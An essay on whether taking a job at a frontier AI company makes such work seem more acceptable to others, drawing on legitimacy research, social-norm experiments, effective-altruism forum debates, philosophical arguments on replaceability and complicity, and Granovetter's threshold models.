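# Does Joining a Frontier AI Company Make the Work More Acceptable? Norms, Legitimacy and Individual Career Choices

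## What it means to say that joining legitimises an industry

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their staff run learning algorithms over enormous amounts of text and other data to produce a model, then adjust how it behaves, test it and sell access to it. The companies hire people for both capabilities work, which is research and engineering aimed at making the models more able, and safety work, which is aimed at making them less dangerous.

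People disagree about whether anyone should be doing capabilities work at the present pace, and many of the doubters work at the companies. In July 2026 employees of nearly a dozen AI firms signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down (AFP, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026). By September more than 1,300 people had signed, and two senior people at Anthropic had gone further. After a colleague resigned in protest, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's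 alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned (both remarks reported in Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* lists insiders' reasons for carrying on: the hope that the benefits outweigh the risk, the belief that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and the fear that a less careful rival will get there first. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that sceptics have often dismissed warnings about existential risk as a way for executives to advertise the power of their products.

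Many people do work that they themselves describe as possibly catastrophic. Observers may conclude that the work cannot be so bad if people like these are willing to do it. If they do, anyone who takes a job at a frontier AI company adds labour and also makes such work more acceptable to colleagues, possible recruits and the public. The norm effect is this change in what others see as common or acceptable, as distinct from the effect of the person's own work. The claim that joining has this effect is hard to test in this loose form, because "acceptable" can mean several things.

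### Legitimacy

Most researchers who write about organisational legitimacy start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of it as a generalised perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of some social system. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, quotes this definition but proposes dropping "desirable" because it invites confusion with reputation and status. The distinction matters for AI because a job at a frontier company can carry great prestige while people still argue about whether anyone should be doing it.

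An organisation can be legitimate on different grounds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on what the organisation does for the person judging it, as when someone approves of an AI company because its chatbot is useful. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the activity is right, or good for society. People can also take an organisation's legitimacy for granted because it is so familiar, or seems so inevitable, that nobody thinks to judge it. The insiders' argument that someone else will build the technology anyway is close to this last ground. Joining could strengthen legitimacy on any of these grounds. A recruit known for worrying about AI risk may tell observers much more about the morality of the work than one who joins for the salary. If enough people of either sort join, the job becomes an ordinary step in a career and people stop asking whether the work is acceptable.

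Deephouse and colleagues also sort organisations into four states: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. Most are accepted, meaning that nobody is actively judging them, while proper ones have recently been judged and approved. Frontier AI companies are debated, at least among people who follow them. The reviewers think this state tends not to last, because people are inclined to settle on a verdict. They also draw on work by Leigh Tost, who argued that people absorb cues about legitimacy passively when nobody is contesting it and start weighing the matter for themselves when somebody is. A famous hire would therefore work better as a cue for people who have not followed the argument over AI. Those who have may treat it as one more thing to argue about, even though a single visible choice might seem to have more influence while opinion is unsettled.

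People can also be wrong about what everyone else thinks. *Legitimacy Revisited* separates an individual's own belief that something is appropriate from the perceived collective verdict, and both of these from the actual amount of agreement among individuals. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri retells a small case from Oregon in the early 1970s. Every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. It could arise in AI, since everyone can see who takes the jobs but far fewer people hear the doubts of those who take them.

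### Norms and expectations

A descriptive norm is what people believe others in their group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe others in the group approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, showed why the distinction matters. In a hospital parking garage with no litter bins, they put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. When the experimenters had scattered rubbish on the floor, 41 percent of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11 percent when they had cleaned it. Drivers presumably knew in both cases that people disapprove of littering, but they saw different evidence of what other people did.

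In the same experiment, some drivers saw an accomplice of the researchers drop a handbill as they approached. Among these drivers, littering rose from 32 to 54 percent in the dirty garage but fell from 14 to 6 percent in the clean one. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the overall pattern was, and Cialdini and colleagues argue that the accomplice made drivers notice the floor. FORRT's *Social Norms* describes a replication by Bergquist and colleagues (2021) in which the state of the surroundings again mattered, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the rule. One conspicuous act can apparently draw attention to the prevailing pattern or start to weaken it, so a lone researcher who joins an AI company from a department where nobody else would does not necessarily shift that department towards joining.

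Bicchieri gives a similar account in terms of expectations. Empirical expectations are beliefs that enough people in the relevant group behave in a certain way. Normative expectations are beliefs that enough of them think one ought to behave that way, and may punish anyone who does not. A driver who assumes that others take their handbills home has an empirical expectation. If she also assumes they would think badly of her for dropping hers, she has a normative one. Bicchieri adds that a social norm exists only where enough people know of the rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold these expectations. A driver who would take her handbill home whatever others did or thought is following a personal rule rather than a social norm.

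The norm effect is limited to researchers whose choice depends on what others do. A colleague's decision to accept capabilities work will not change the choice of a researcher who would refuse it whatever everyone else did, or of one who would accept it anyway. The researchers in between may differ in how many others they need to see accept first.

What people do can also conflict with what they say one ought to do, and frontier AI looks like such a case. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009) studied this conflict in a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They told some players both how earlier participants had behaved and what earlier participants thought was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), when the two messages conflicted, only the one about behaviour affected players' choices. If the same were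 true of careers, a researcher who joined a company and published her misgivings would influence people more by joining than by publishing. It may well not be, because a person choosing a career has months to think, can ask the researcher what she meant, and has much more at stake than a player in a laboratory game.

### Four claims to test separately

Joining may signal endorsement to outsiders. A journalist or regulator who sees a thoughtful person join Anthropic might infer that the company's conduct must be acceptable. People who take these jobs sometimes publish their reservations to limit that inference. An experimenter could tell half of a random sample that a known critic of the industry had just joined a company, tell the other half that the critic had turned the job down, and ask everyone to rate the company. Higher ratings in the first group would support the claim. If the first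 group dismissed the critic as a sell-out but rated the company no higher than the second group did, that would count against it.

The nearest thing to such a test is *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026), which reports two survey experiments in Germany with 1,866 participants, one about a public consultation and the other about a COVID-19 testing and vaccination centre. The experiments varied how much endorsement the organisation had, whether authorities backed it, and whether it was a public body or a private firm. Endorsement affected people's judgements, but the strongest and most consistent influence was whether they thought this was the right sort of organisation for the task. Disapproval from an authority also outweighed high endorsement. By analogy, someone who thinks private firms should not build superhuman AI may not much care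 who works at them. The analogy is loose, since the experiments did not test what observers infer from one employee's decision to take a job.

Applied to peers, the claim is that when someone joins, the work looks common to the rest of the group. Group size matters a great deal here. One student leaving a doctoral cohort of 20 is 5 percent of it, whereas outsiders would not notice one more name on a staff list of thousands. A researcher could test the claim by asking members of comparable groups what share of their peers would accept a frontier AI job, before and after someone in some of the groups takes one, and comparing the guesses with the true share. A jump in the guesses only in the groups that someone left would support the claim. No change in any group would count against it, and might be expected in departments where students already see these companies as the usual destination.

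People can think something is common and still condemn it, as they do with litter, so the claim that joining makes people less willing to disapprove needs its own evidence. A friend's new job can make it awkward to call the work wrong in front of them. Evidence for the claim would be people becoming slower to criticise the industry after someone close to them joins it, and it would help to question them privately as well. If they keep their private opinion but stop voicing it, the cause is probably social pressure; if their opinion changes too, the friend may simply have persuaded them. If they remained as critical as before, both in private and around others, that would count against the claim.

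The events of 2026 already rule out a crude version of the claim that joining legitimises an industry, in which employment keeps people silent. Hubinger, Marks and more than a thousand petitioners voiced alarm while employed in the industry. They might still have said more from outside, and asking for a way to slow down is weaker than calling the work wrong. Their example also doesn't show whether their friends have become less willing to object.

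The claim that joining draws in further recruits is about behaviour, and counting the colleagues who follow someone is a misleading way to test it. Suppose three former colleagues follow a researcher to OpenAI within a year. She may have made the move look respectable, but she may equally have referred them or told them what the job paid, or they might have gone anyway. A fairer test would compare the colleagues of people who accepted offers with the colleagues of similar people who declined, leaving out anyone who received a referral or inside information. If the first group still applied more often, that would support the claim, while finding no difference would count against it. More applications without more hiring would be a weaker result, since the company would have a better choice of staff but not a larger workforce.

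The four can change in different directions. If a well-known safety researcher joins a company, her arrival might reassure the public about it but anger her former colleagues and harden opinion against it in her field.

### Labour and the norm effect

The legitimising effect of joining doesn't depend on the work the new employee does. If she joined in secret, the company would have her labour, but outsiders wouldn't know she had joined. If she announced the job widely and then fell ill before her first day, the announcement might already have changed some minds even though she had done no work. Real cases usually involve both effects, and they can conflict. For example, a safety researcher may make a model less dangerous while making the company that trains it look more respectable.

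Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same job if this person declined it, is usually an argument about labour. If the next candidate is nearly as good, declining removes little work. The argument also applies in part to the effect on norms, because the replacement joins too and the number of people visibly doing the work stays the same. But a different circle of colleagues sees one of its members join, and the company can point to a different name. That difference may be slight for an unknown engineer, but a company would have much more trouble replacing someone publicly known for having warned against it.

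### The available evidence

Public explanations from people who faced the choice are good evidence of what they intended or feared, but poor evidence of how anyone reacted. Formal models can show how one choice might spread through a group, given assumptions about how its members respond to each other. Experiments on norms measure actual behaviour, though often in small settings such as a parking garage. Histories of other professions' disputes over tainted or newly commercial work record the outcomes without isolating any one person's effect on them. Surveys of AI researchers and students capture opinions but seldom link them to a particular colleague's career move. Resignations and open letters at AI companies are the most direct evidence, but they concern leaving and protesting, and joining may not have the opposite effect to leaving.

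No published study appears to have cleanly isolated, through randomisation or otherwise, how one person joining an AI company affects what anybody else thinks or does. Companies do not make offers at random, and the people whose moves attract notice are unusual in other ways that might explain what their colleagues do next. Hiring records held by the companies could partly solve this problem by allowing a comparison between the colleagues of applicants who narrowly received an offer and the colleagues of those who narrowly missed one.

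## What people say when they decide whether to join

Until someone opens such records, anyone studying how joining affects other people has to start with what people say about it. Much of the public argument takes place among researchers who worry about catastrophe from AI. Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and they argue about one another's jobs on its forum and on LessWrong, a related site. Engineers who join OpenAI for interesting work and excellent pay rarely publish essays about it, so the written record heavily overrepresents people who found the choice hard.

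### The charge that joining lends legitimacy

In a 2024 forum argument about OpenAI, one commenter wrote that anyone who works there gives some legitimacy to the whole company, including dangerous work done elsewhere in it, even if their own job is harmless. A safety researcher would therefore have to do enough good to make up for that for her work to be a net benefit. The commenter didn't say how much harm the added legitimacy does. If it does very little, almost any useful research outweighs it, and the argument has little bearing on whether to take the job.

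A more specific version comes from the third expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities, and anonymously published the 11 answers it received. The expert wrote that doing such work undermines the good cultural effect that would follow if all conscientious people refused it until there was a better plan for alignment. Such a refusal would be a public signal, and each person who took the work anyway would make it less convincing. But this argument depends on conscientious people actually refusing, and plenty already work at the companies, so one more may not weaken the signal much. The expert also considered the cultural effect secondary, completely outweighed by the direct effect of bringing dangerous AI closer.

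The eighth expert in the same collection thought much of the benefit of having safety researchers in the field came from their influence on its norms and organisations, rather than from their research. This expert also played down the harm of one more person doing capabilities work, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, and one more would add 1/6,000 to that number. These two contributors agree that a person's example matters but disagree about whom it affects. If an employee's example can persuade colleagues to take safety seriously, it can presumably also persuade outsiders that the company is respectable. Someone who thinks her labour will have a negligible effect but her influence will be large should therefore count both kinds of influence.

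Holly Elmore, the best-known critic of people who join, runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told employees of frontier companies to quit. In 2016 she had thought it was worth putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, but she changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were racing each other. She wrote that a company of a thousand people will influence an idealist who joins it, rather than the reverse.

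That warning is about the person who joins, but in the replies Elmore also made an argument about everyone else. She wrote that the real harm was that the companies keep effective altruists from speaking out about danger. Some, she said, have signed non-disclosure agreements, while others hope to be hired, want to cooperate with people who work there, or defer to their friends. Apart from the agreements, these pressures can affect people who have never worked for an AI company, so this is a version of the claim that joining makes others less willing to disapprove. Elmore gave no examples of people who had kept quiet for these reasons, but examples would be hard to find because people seldom announce why they are keeping quiet.

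Owen Cotton-Barratt, another forum member, replied that people who want jobs in AI policy probably feel more pressure to stay quiet than people who deal with the companies. He also thought that working at a company gives someone a better platform. Google DeepMind had recently published a paper on safety, and he believed that it would have had much less effect on public discussion if an unaffiliated group had written it. If he is right, the researcher gains prestige from the company, which counts against the view that every recruit lends the company her own. Few outsiders have heard of a typical new engineer before OpenAI hires her, so only recruits who are already well known have much prestige to lend.

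Joe Rogero, who writes about the risk of human extinction from AI, says that several promising software engineers have asked him whether to work at a frontier company and that he always tells them no. He argues mostly that the companies use safety research to improve their products and that the pressure to keep advancing distorts what their employees think and say. But he also believes that most safety work at the companies "enables or excuses continued scaling". Safety work can excuse scaling only if someone accepts the excuse, as a politician might by deciding that regulation can wait because a company has a respected safety team.

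In another forum discussion, a commenter doubted that safety teams earn companies much goodwill, because research on human extinction strikes most outsiders as strange and there are easier ways to look responsible. Another replied that people who take extinction seriously are influential and include good machine learning researchers whom the companies would like to hire. The two may have had different audiences in mind, since a safety team could do little for a company's reputation with the general public and still make it much easier to recruit a graduate student who worries about extinction.

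### The careers adviser and its job board

An adviser who recommends a company can reach many more people than an employee who joins one. In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless for organisations like 80,000 Hours to keep advertising its jobs. Raemon thought they should drop Anthropic's jobs too, though the case was less clear. An earlier critic had compared the listings to a brand partnership, in which some of 80,000 Hours' reputation for wanting to do good passes to the companies it lists.

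The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that listing a role doesn't endorse the organisation. After the bad news about OpenAI that spring, the board had cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and it added a note to its entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic linking to a longer article about working at AI companies. A critic answered that what 80,000 Hours meant by a listing didn't matter, because people who trusted it would see the listing and conclude that OpenAI was a good place to work. Others suggested removing OpenAI's logo, replacing its name with something like "Harmful frontier AI Lab", or putting such roles in a separate section.

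Both sides could be right, since one was describing what the adviser meant and the other what a job-seeker would infer. An adviser could test what job-seekers infer fairly easily by showing some visitors the listing with the note, others the listing without it, and a third group no listing, then asking them all what they thought of the company. If the note made no difference, the critics would have a strong case for a blunter label.

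80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It favours some roles in safety research, governance and information security, partly because someone in such a role can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. It advises against most other roles, including research on more powerful models and jobs in marketing, sales, fundraising and operations, unless the candidate has great confidence in the company's leadership.

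The article discusses at length the work itself and how a job affects the employee's skills, finances and beliefs. It does not consider what other people might infer from her decision to take the job. 80,000 Hours comes closest when it warns that an irresponsible company can normalise disregard for standards across the industry, but that warning is about the example the company sets.

The advice about influence inside the companies has become more modest. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' advice, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed the chance to shape the company's approach among the main advantages. The current version treats influence over a company's culture or decisions as a possible bonus and says it probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. If recruits have less influence on their employers than people once hoped, there is less benefit to weigh against whatever legitimacy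 they lend those companies, which makes the neglected question more important.

### Whether to criticise people who join

In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) describes hearing someone at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area jokingly accuse a friend of selling out by working for a large AI company. Eevee asks people to stop making such accusations, arguing that outsiders rarely know why someone took a job, that people dislike unsolicited advice, and that nobody knows which strategy for making AI safe will work. Eevee later clarified that the request covered people who do safety work at the companies, not those who work on capabilities.

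Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought that a person's standing in the movement should depend partly on their career, since most of their effect on the world will probably come from it. But he wanted critics to have honest conversations instead of applying social pressure. He also warned that a company can describe work as safety when it mainly makes the company money. Another member, levin, said that people who never hear criticism don't learn that others think their work is harmful and may be judging them for it. Larks thought that people in these jobs often did good, but he would not wait to be asked before commenting, just as he would not wait if a friend planned to drive home drunk.

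If everyone had done as Eevee asked, people would still have seen their friends take jobs at AI companies but would have heard much less disapproval, and they might have concluded that hardly anybody minded. Pluralistic ignorance could arise this way even among people who have thought carefully about the subject. Open criticism makes that mistake less likely, whether or not it persuades anyone to turn down a job. The drawback Eevee had in mind is that someone whose old friends treat her as a traitor may spend more time with colleagues who don't. Her views may then drift, which is why 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company.

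Eevee assumed that safety researchers at the companies had probably already weighed the obvious objections. In reply, Søren Elverlin described meeting, at a party, an Anthropic developer who worked on capabilities, put the chance of doom at 50 percent, and did not seem to have thought much about safety. This is one person's recollection, and the developer was not a safety researcher. It still helps balance a record that consists mostly of essays by people who agonised over the decision.

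The forum's votes give a rough idea of what its members approve of. Eevee's request scored −4, and Habryka's objection to it scored 60. Raemon's call to remove OpenAI from the job board scored 266. Elmore's 2025 post, which condemned everyone at the companies, scored only 2, while Cotton-Barratt's reply that it was overstated and likely harmful scored 52. Members seem to have accepted criticism of a company and of individual career choices, but rejected a blanket condemnation. Some no doubt voted on Elmore's tone, and the people who vote on such posts are not a random sample of the movement.

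### Carlsmith's disclaimer

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led research on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He published a long explanation that included arguments against joining, among them the concern that his choice would signal more endorsement than he felt and lead people to trust Anthropic too much.

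He said he wrote partly to show people how much he endorsed. He thought the technology Anthropic and its competitors were building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He expected to be more worried about misaligned AI than most of his new colleagues, and thought he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company did. He did not intend to defend everything Anthropic did, or to object publicly whenever he disagreed.

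Carlsmith also conceded that his move was partly an endorsement of Anthropic, because he felt more comfortable joining it than he would have joining some of its competitors. But he did not want people to conclude that he thought the work was safe or the company's conduct beyond reproach.

People who follow the forums could read all this or hear about it secondhand. A student in another field, a journalist or a legislative aide might learn only that a prominent person worried about AI had gone to work for Anthropic. Tost's work suggests that such people are the most likely to take the cue at face value, and they are also the least likely to read the several thousand words Carlsmith wrote. The disclaimer probably worked best on people who already knew what he thought.

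It may have had an unintended effect even on them. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with Elmore for the website Foom, begins with the interviewer's reaction to the news. The interviewer had read Carlsmith's explanation, found the reasoning anguished, and felt that he deserved at least some understanding. Then Elmore posted a single word, "Sellout", and the interviewer wondered whether their own view had been too forgiving. First-hand reports of an observer changing their mind are rare in this debate, although this one comes from a single person who was already paying close attention.

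Carlsmith had written some damning things about the industry, and this reader came away more sympathetic to his decision to join it. A disclaimer like his can lower people's opinion of a company while making a job there easier to accept, because they see that a careful person can believe the criticisms and still join. Someone with similar fears and an offer from OpenAI could use the same reasoning.

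Elmore's complaint was much the same. She told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that laying out the reasons against doing something is not enough if you then do it, and that she could not stand to see people congratulating Carlsmith. She also thought his arrival had made many people at Anthropic feel better about being there, because he was so well liked and had made the same choice. If so, his stated doubts may have added to the comfort, since an employee with private misgivings would be more reassured by a recruit who shared them than by one who had none. But this was Elmore's impression of people at a company she campaigns against, and Anthropic's employees could confirm or deny it.

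Shapira suggested that recruits make demands before joining. If he worked at Anthropic, he would at least want to pin a message to his online profile saying that he worked there and that somebody should stop the company. A warning that short would spread with the news in a way that a long essay can't. Elmore wished people would set conditions but doubted that the company would keep to them, because in her view it had already abandoned earlier safety commitments and employees who had helped write them had stayed.

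Carlsmith could also have made his position public by signing the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. When a commenter asked why his name was missing, Carlsmith replied that he supported the right sort of global ban but wanted to think more about the condition of public support, and that he might still sign. He had good reason to be careful, but signing would have made his position easier for strangers to find than a paragraph in an essay did.

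### Equity and the choice of example

Readers also asked Carlsmith about money. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which could lose value if the company put safety ahead of commercial success. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest and decided to accept the shares for the time being. He mentioned the good he could do by donating, as well as his own security, his family, and his freedom to choose later work.

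He was unsure what norm he would promote by refusing shares. It might be that nobody at a frontier AI company should own shares in it, that safety staff should receive the same total pay in cash, or that safety staff should accept much less pay than their colleagues. The last norm would make safety jobs less attractive than capabilities jobs, especially to researchers who care about both safety and money. Someone who joins a company or refuses its shares can't control which norm other people take from that example.

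Another Anthropic employee said they had considered irrevocably committing all their shares to charity, mainly so that outsiders could see that one person on the staff was free of that bias. Somebody in the same discussion pointed out that the effect would depend on the audience. Outsiders often assume that warnings about extinction are good for business, so they might more readily believe an employee without shares. Colleagues might listen more to someone who stood to lose as much as they did and still argued for caution.

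The employee also reported hardly ever thinking about the value of the shares when arguing for things that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. That objection applies to most of what anyone says about joining. Carlsmith's essay is good evidence of the reasons he weighed. But a recruit who sincerely says she came for the research may not know whether a friend's earlier move made the job seem normal. She knows even less about how her own move affected people who never mentioned it to her.

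### George the chemist

Philosophers debated a similar choice long before AI companies existed. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and has poor health, a family to support and no job. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The chemist points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

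A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would apparently have to tell George to take the job. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and he objected that this answer would make George treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation that other people's plans had largely settled. The objection is about George's integrity, and it would hold even if nobody ever found out where he worked.

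Williams also considered whether George might set a precedent for others. He accepted that people take what someone has done as a sign of what is acceptable, and that this depends on how public the act is and who performs it. But he thought it made no difference here, because George was too obscure and other chemists had probably made up their minds about such weapons. Neither reason clearly applies to AI, since Carlsmith was well known in his field and many students and engineers have yet to decide what they think of the companies.

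Williams added that a harmful precedent must involve confusion. If taking the job is the best thing for George to do, it is also the best thing for anyone in the same position who copies him. Harm comes only from people who copy him without noticing that their position is different. Williams did not think this made the effect any less real, since people often make this mistake.

In the dispute over the job board, for example, one participant worried that people who saw a few OpenAI safety jobs listed would assume the board also recommended the company's other roles. Similarly, Carlsmith might be right to join Anthropic to work on Claude's character, but an engineer might wrongly take his decision as permission to join and make the models more capable. A recruit who wants to limit this sort of harm should explain what is specific to her own case, as well as what she dislikes about the company.

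### "If I don't, someone else will"

The older chemist's argument rests on replaceability. Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), which also discusses a scientist who takes a job in weapons research. Glover distinguished two excuses that are easy to confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that someone else will make it if I don't.

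Glover answered the first with an example. A hundred people in a village are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but together they take all the food. Glover concluded that we should count tiny shares of a harm instead of treating them as zero. One recruit's effect on how acceptable AI work seems may likewise be too small to detect and still be worth counting.

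He took the second excuse more seriously. If someone else really would do the same thing, refusing does not change the direct result. A person who cares about consequences then has to consider the side effects of refusing, which can include the example it sets. The effect on norms therefore matters most when a person is easiest to replace, because their labour then makes little difference.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found 80,000 Hours, used replaceability differently in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that someone might do more good by earning a large salary in a morally controversial industry, such as finance, and giving much of it away than by working for a charity. He reasoned that somebody else would have taken the job and done any harm that came with it, but probably would not have made the donations. In later advice for 80,000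 Hours, he and Benjamin Todd warned that taking a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater good is nearly always a mistake.

80,000 Hours now gives replaceability little weight for AI companies. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she will do more harm than that candidate would. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra willing applicant may lead to an extra employee. Safety teams may be different, since by most accounts far more people want to join them than they can hire.

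### When a replacement cancels the norm effect

If an unknown engineer declines a job and someone equally unknown takes it, the company ends up the same size, so the norm argument fails for anyone who judges how common such work is by the company's size. Her refusal still determines which colleagues see one of their own take the job, and whether that does any good depends on the two groups. If nobody in her department has ever taken such a job, and half the graduates of her replacement's department do, her refusal may preserve a norm in her department while changing little in the other. If the departments are reversed, she might have done less harm by accepting.

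A replacement may do the same work without lending the company the same reputation. A forum critic who wanted careers advisers to stop recommending the companies said he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join them. He thought the public would be more likely to see the work as harmful if conscientious people visibly withheld their approval. The usual reply is that a company staffed by people who don't worry about safety would be more dangerous. Both can be true, as in George's case. If he took the job, his reluctance would slow the weapons research, but his presence would make the laboratory look like a place where decent people work.

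People who justify joining by saying they are better than their replacements face a problem if what makes them better is a reputation for caution or independence. Observers can see that reputation too, and may find the company more reassuring because of it. A famous critic of the industry can't avoid this problem, though an obscure engineer who quietly cares about safety can. But the company gains less from hiring a famous critic if it already employs several well-known people who worry about AI. Working out how fast the gain shrinks would take a formal model.

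The replaceability argument also assumes that the next candidate will accept. Critics such as the third expert in 80,000 Hours' collection hope that if enough people refuse, the next candidate will become less willing to accept. A refusal might make the job harder to fill in a small field whose members watch one another closely, but it almost certainly would not when there are thousands of applicants who have never heard of the person who refused.

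A refusal must also be visible to set an example. A new job appears on the company's website and the employee's online profile, but a declined offer usually stays private. Many people would find it boastful to announce a refusal, and friends who had accepted similar offers might take it as criticism.

In the discussion of Elmore's 2025 post, a forum member asked her what would happen if effective altruists left the frontier companies all at once and people who cared less about safety replaced them. She answered that almost nothing would change at the companies but that the AI safety movement would become clearer and less impotent. At least where safety is concerned, her case for quitting depends on whether people outside the companies would notice and think differently as a result, and hardly on the companies losing labour. She offered no evidence that outsiders would respond this way.

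### Complicity

Some philosophers think that a person can share responsibility for a wrong without making any difference to it. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman changed the outcome. If building frontier AI at the present pace is wrong, then under Kutz's principle a capabilities researcher is not excused by the fact that someone else would have done her job. She would be just as accountable if she kept the job secret, because the principle does not depend on how her choice affects other people's opinions.

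In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that complicity is a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the wrong is, how much a person knowingly contributes to it, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. One of their examples is the aid agencies in the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where food and medicine kept refugees alive but also sustained the killers who controlled the camps. They argue that an agency could be complicit and still be right to stay. Carlsmith defended joining Anthropic in a similar way. He thought the company was probably good for the world on balance, but said a person could be right to work there even if it wasn't, provided her own work did enough good.

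Lepora and Goodin also distinguish contributing to a wrong from merely associating with the people who commit it. The norm effect could turn association into contribution. If legislators delay a law, or graduates who had doubts apply for jobs, because a respected researcher works at a company, she has helped the company do whatever it goes on to do. A safety researcher who never makes a model more capable could be complicit in this way, but only if her working there reassured somebody.

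## How one person's choice could shift a norm, in models

How much one recruit's decision to join reassures the people watching her depends on how they form their own views. Social scientists have modelled this in several ways, and the same person can be decisive in one model and irrelevant in another. Nobody designed these models to describe AI researchers, and all the numbers in the AI examples are illustrative.

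### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else joins in.

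The two crowds are nearly identical, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens. People could misread career choices in the same way. If half the doctoral students in one department join frontier AI companies and hardly any in another do, the two groups may still have almost the same opinions about the work.

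The chain in this example is so easily broken only because Granovetter put exactly one person at each threshold, so it doesn't show that anyone's choice can make or break a norm. Even in his example, the effect depends on where the person is in the chain. If the person with a threshold of 90 had a threshold of 91 instead, 90 people would still riot. Now suppose there were two people at each threshold from 0 to 49. Any one of them could go home and the other 99 would still act, because the other person at the same threshold would keep the chain going. Or suppose one person will act alone and everybody else wants to see at least ten others act first. A second volunteer would then change nobody's mind, and neither would a third.

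A person is pivotal only if her choice raises the number of people who have joined to a level at which somebody else would join too. In a department where five students have joined AI companies, a sixth can directly influence only those who would join after six others had but not after five, and there may be no such students.

Some groups are much closer to tipping than others. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds for joining a riot, which followed a bell curve around an average of 25, and then increased their spread. The number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, although the average threshold had not changed. One extra instigator could matter enormously near that point but hardly at all far from it, and nobody knows how close any group of AI researchers is to such a point.

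Friendships can change whether someone joins. In one of Granovetter's examples, a woman will join a riot once half the crowd has. Only 48 of the 100 people are rioting, but they include 15 of her 20 friends there, and she gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so she joins. A researcher with many friends at Anthropic might likewise see working there as the usual choice even if most people in her field work elsewhere. But friendships can also stop a riot from spreading, because the person who would join next may not know the people who have already joined. When Granovetter and his co-workers added friendships to the original crowd in simulations, the most common result was a single rioter.

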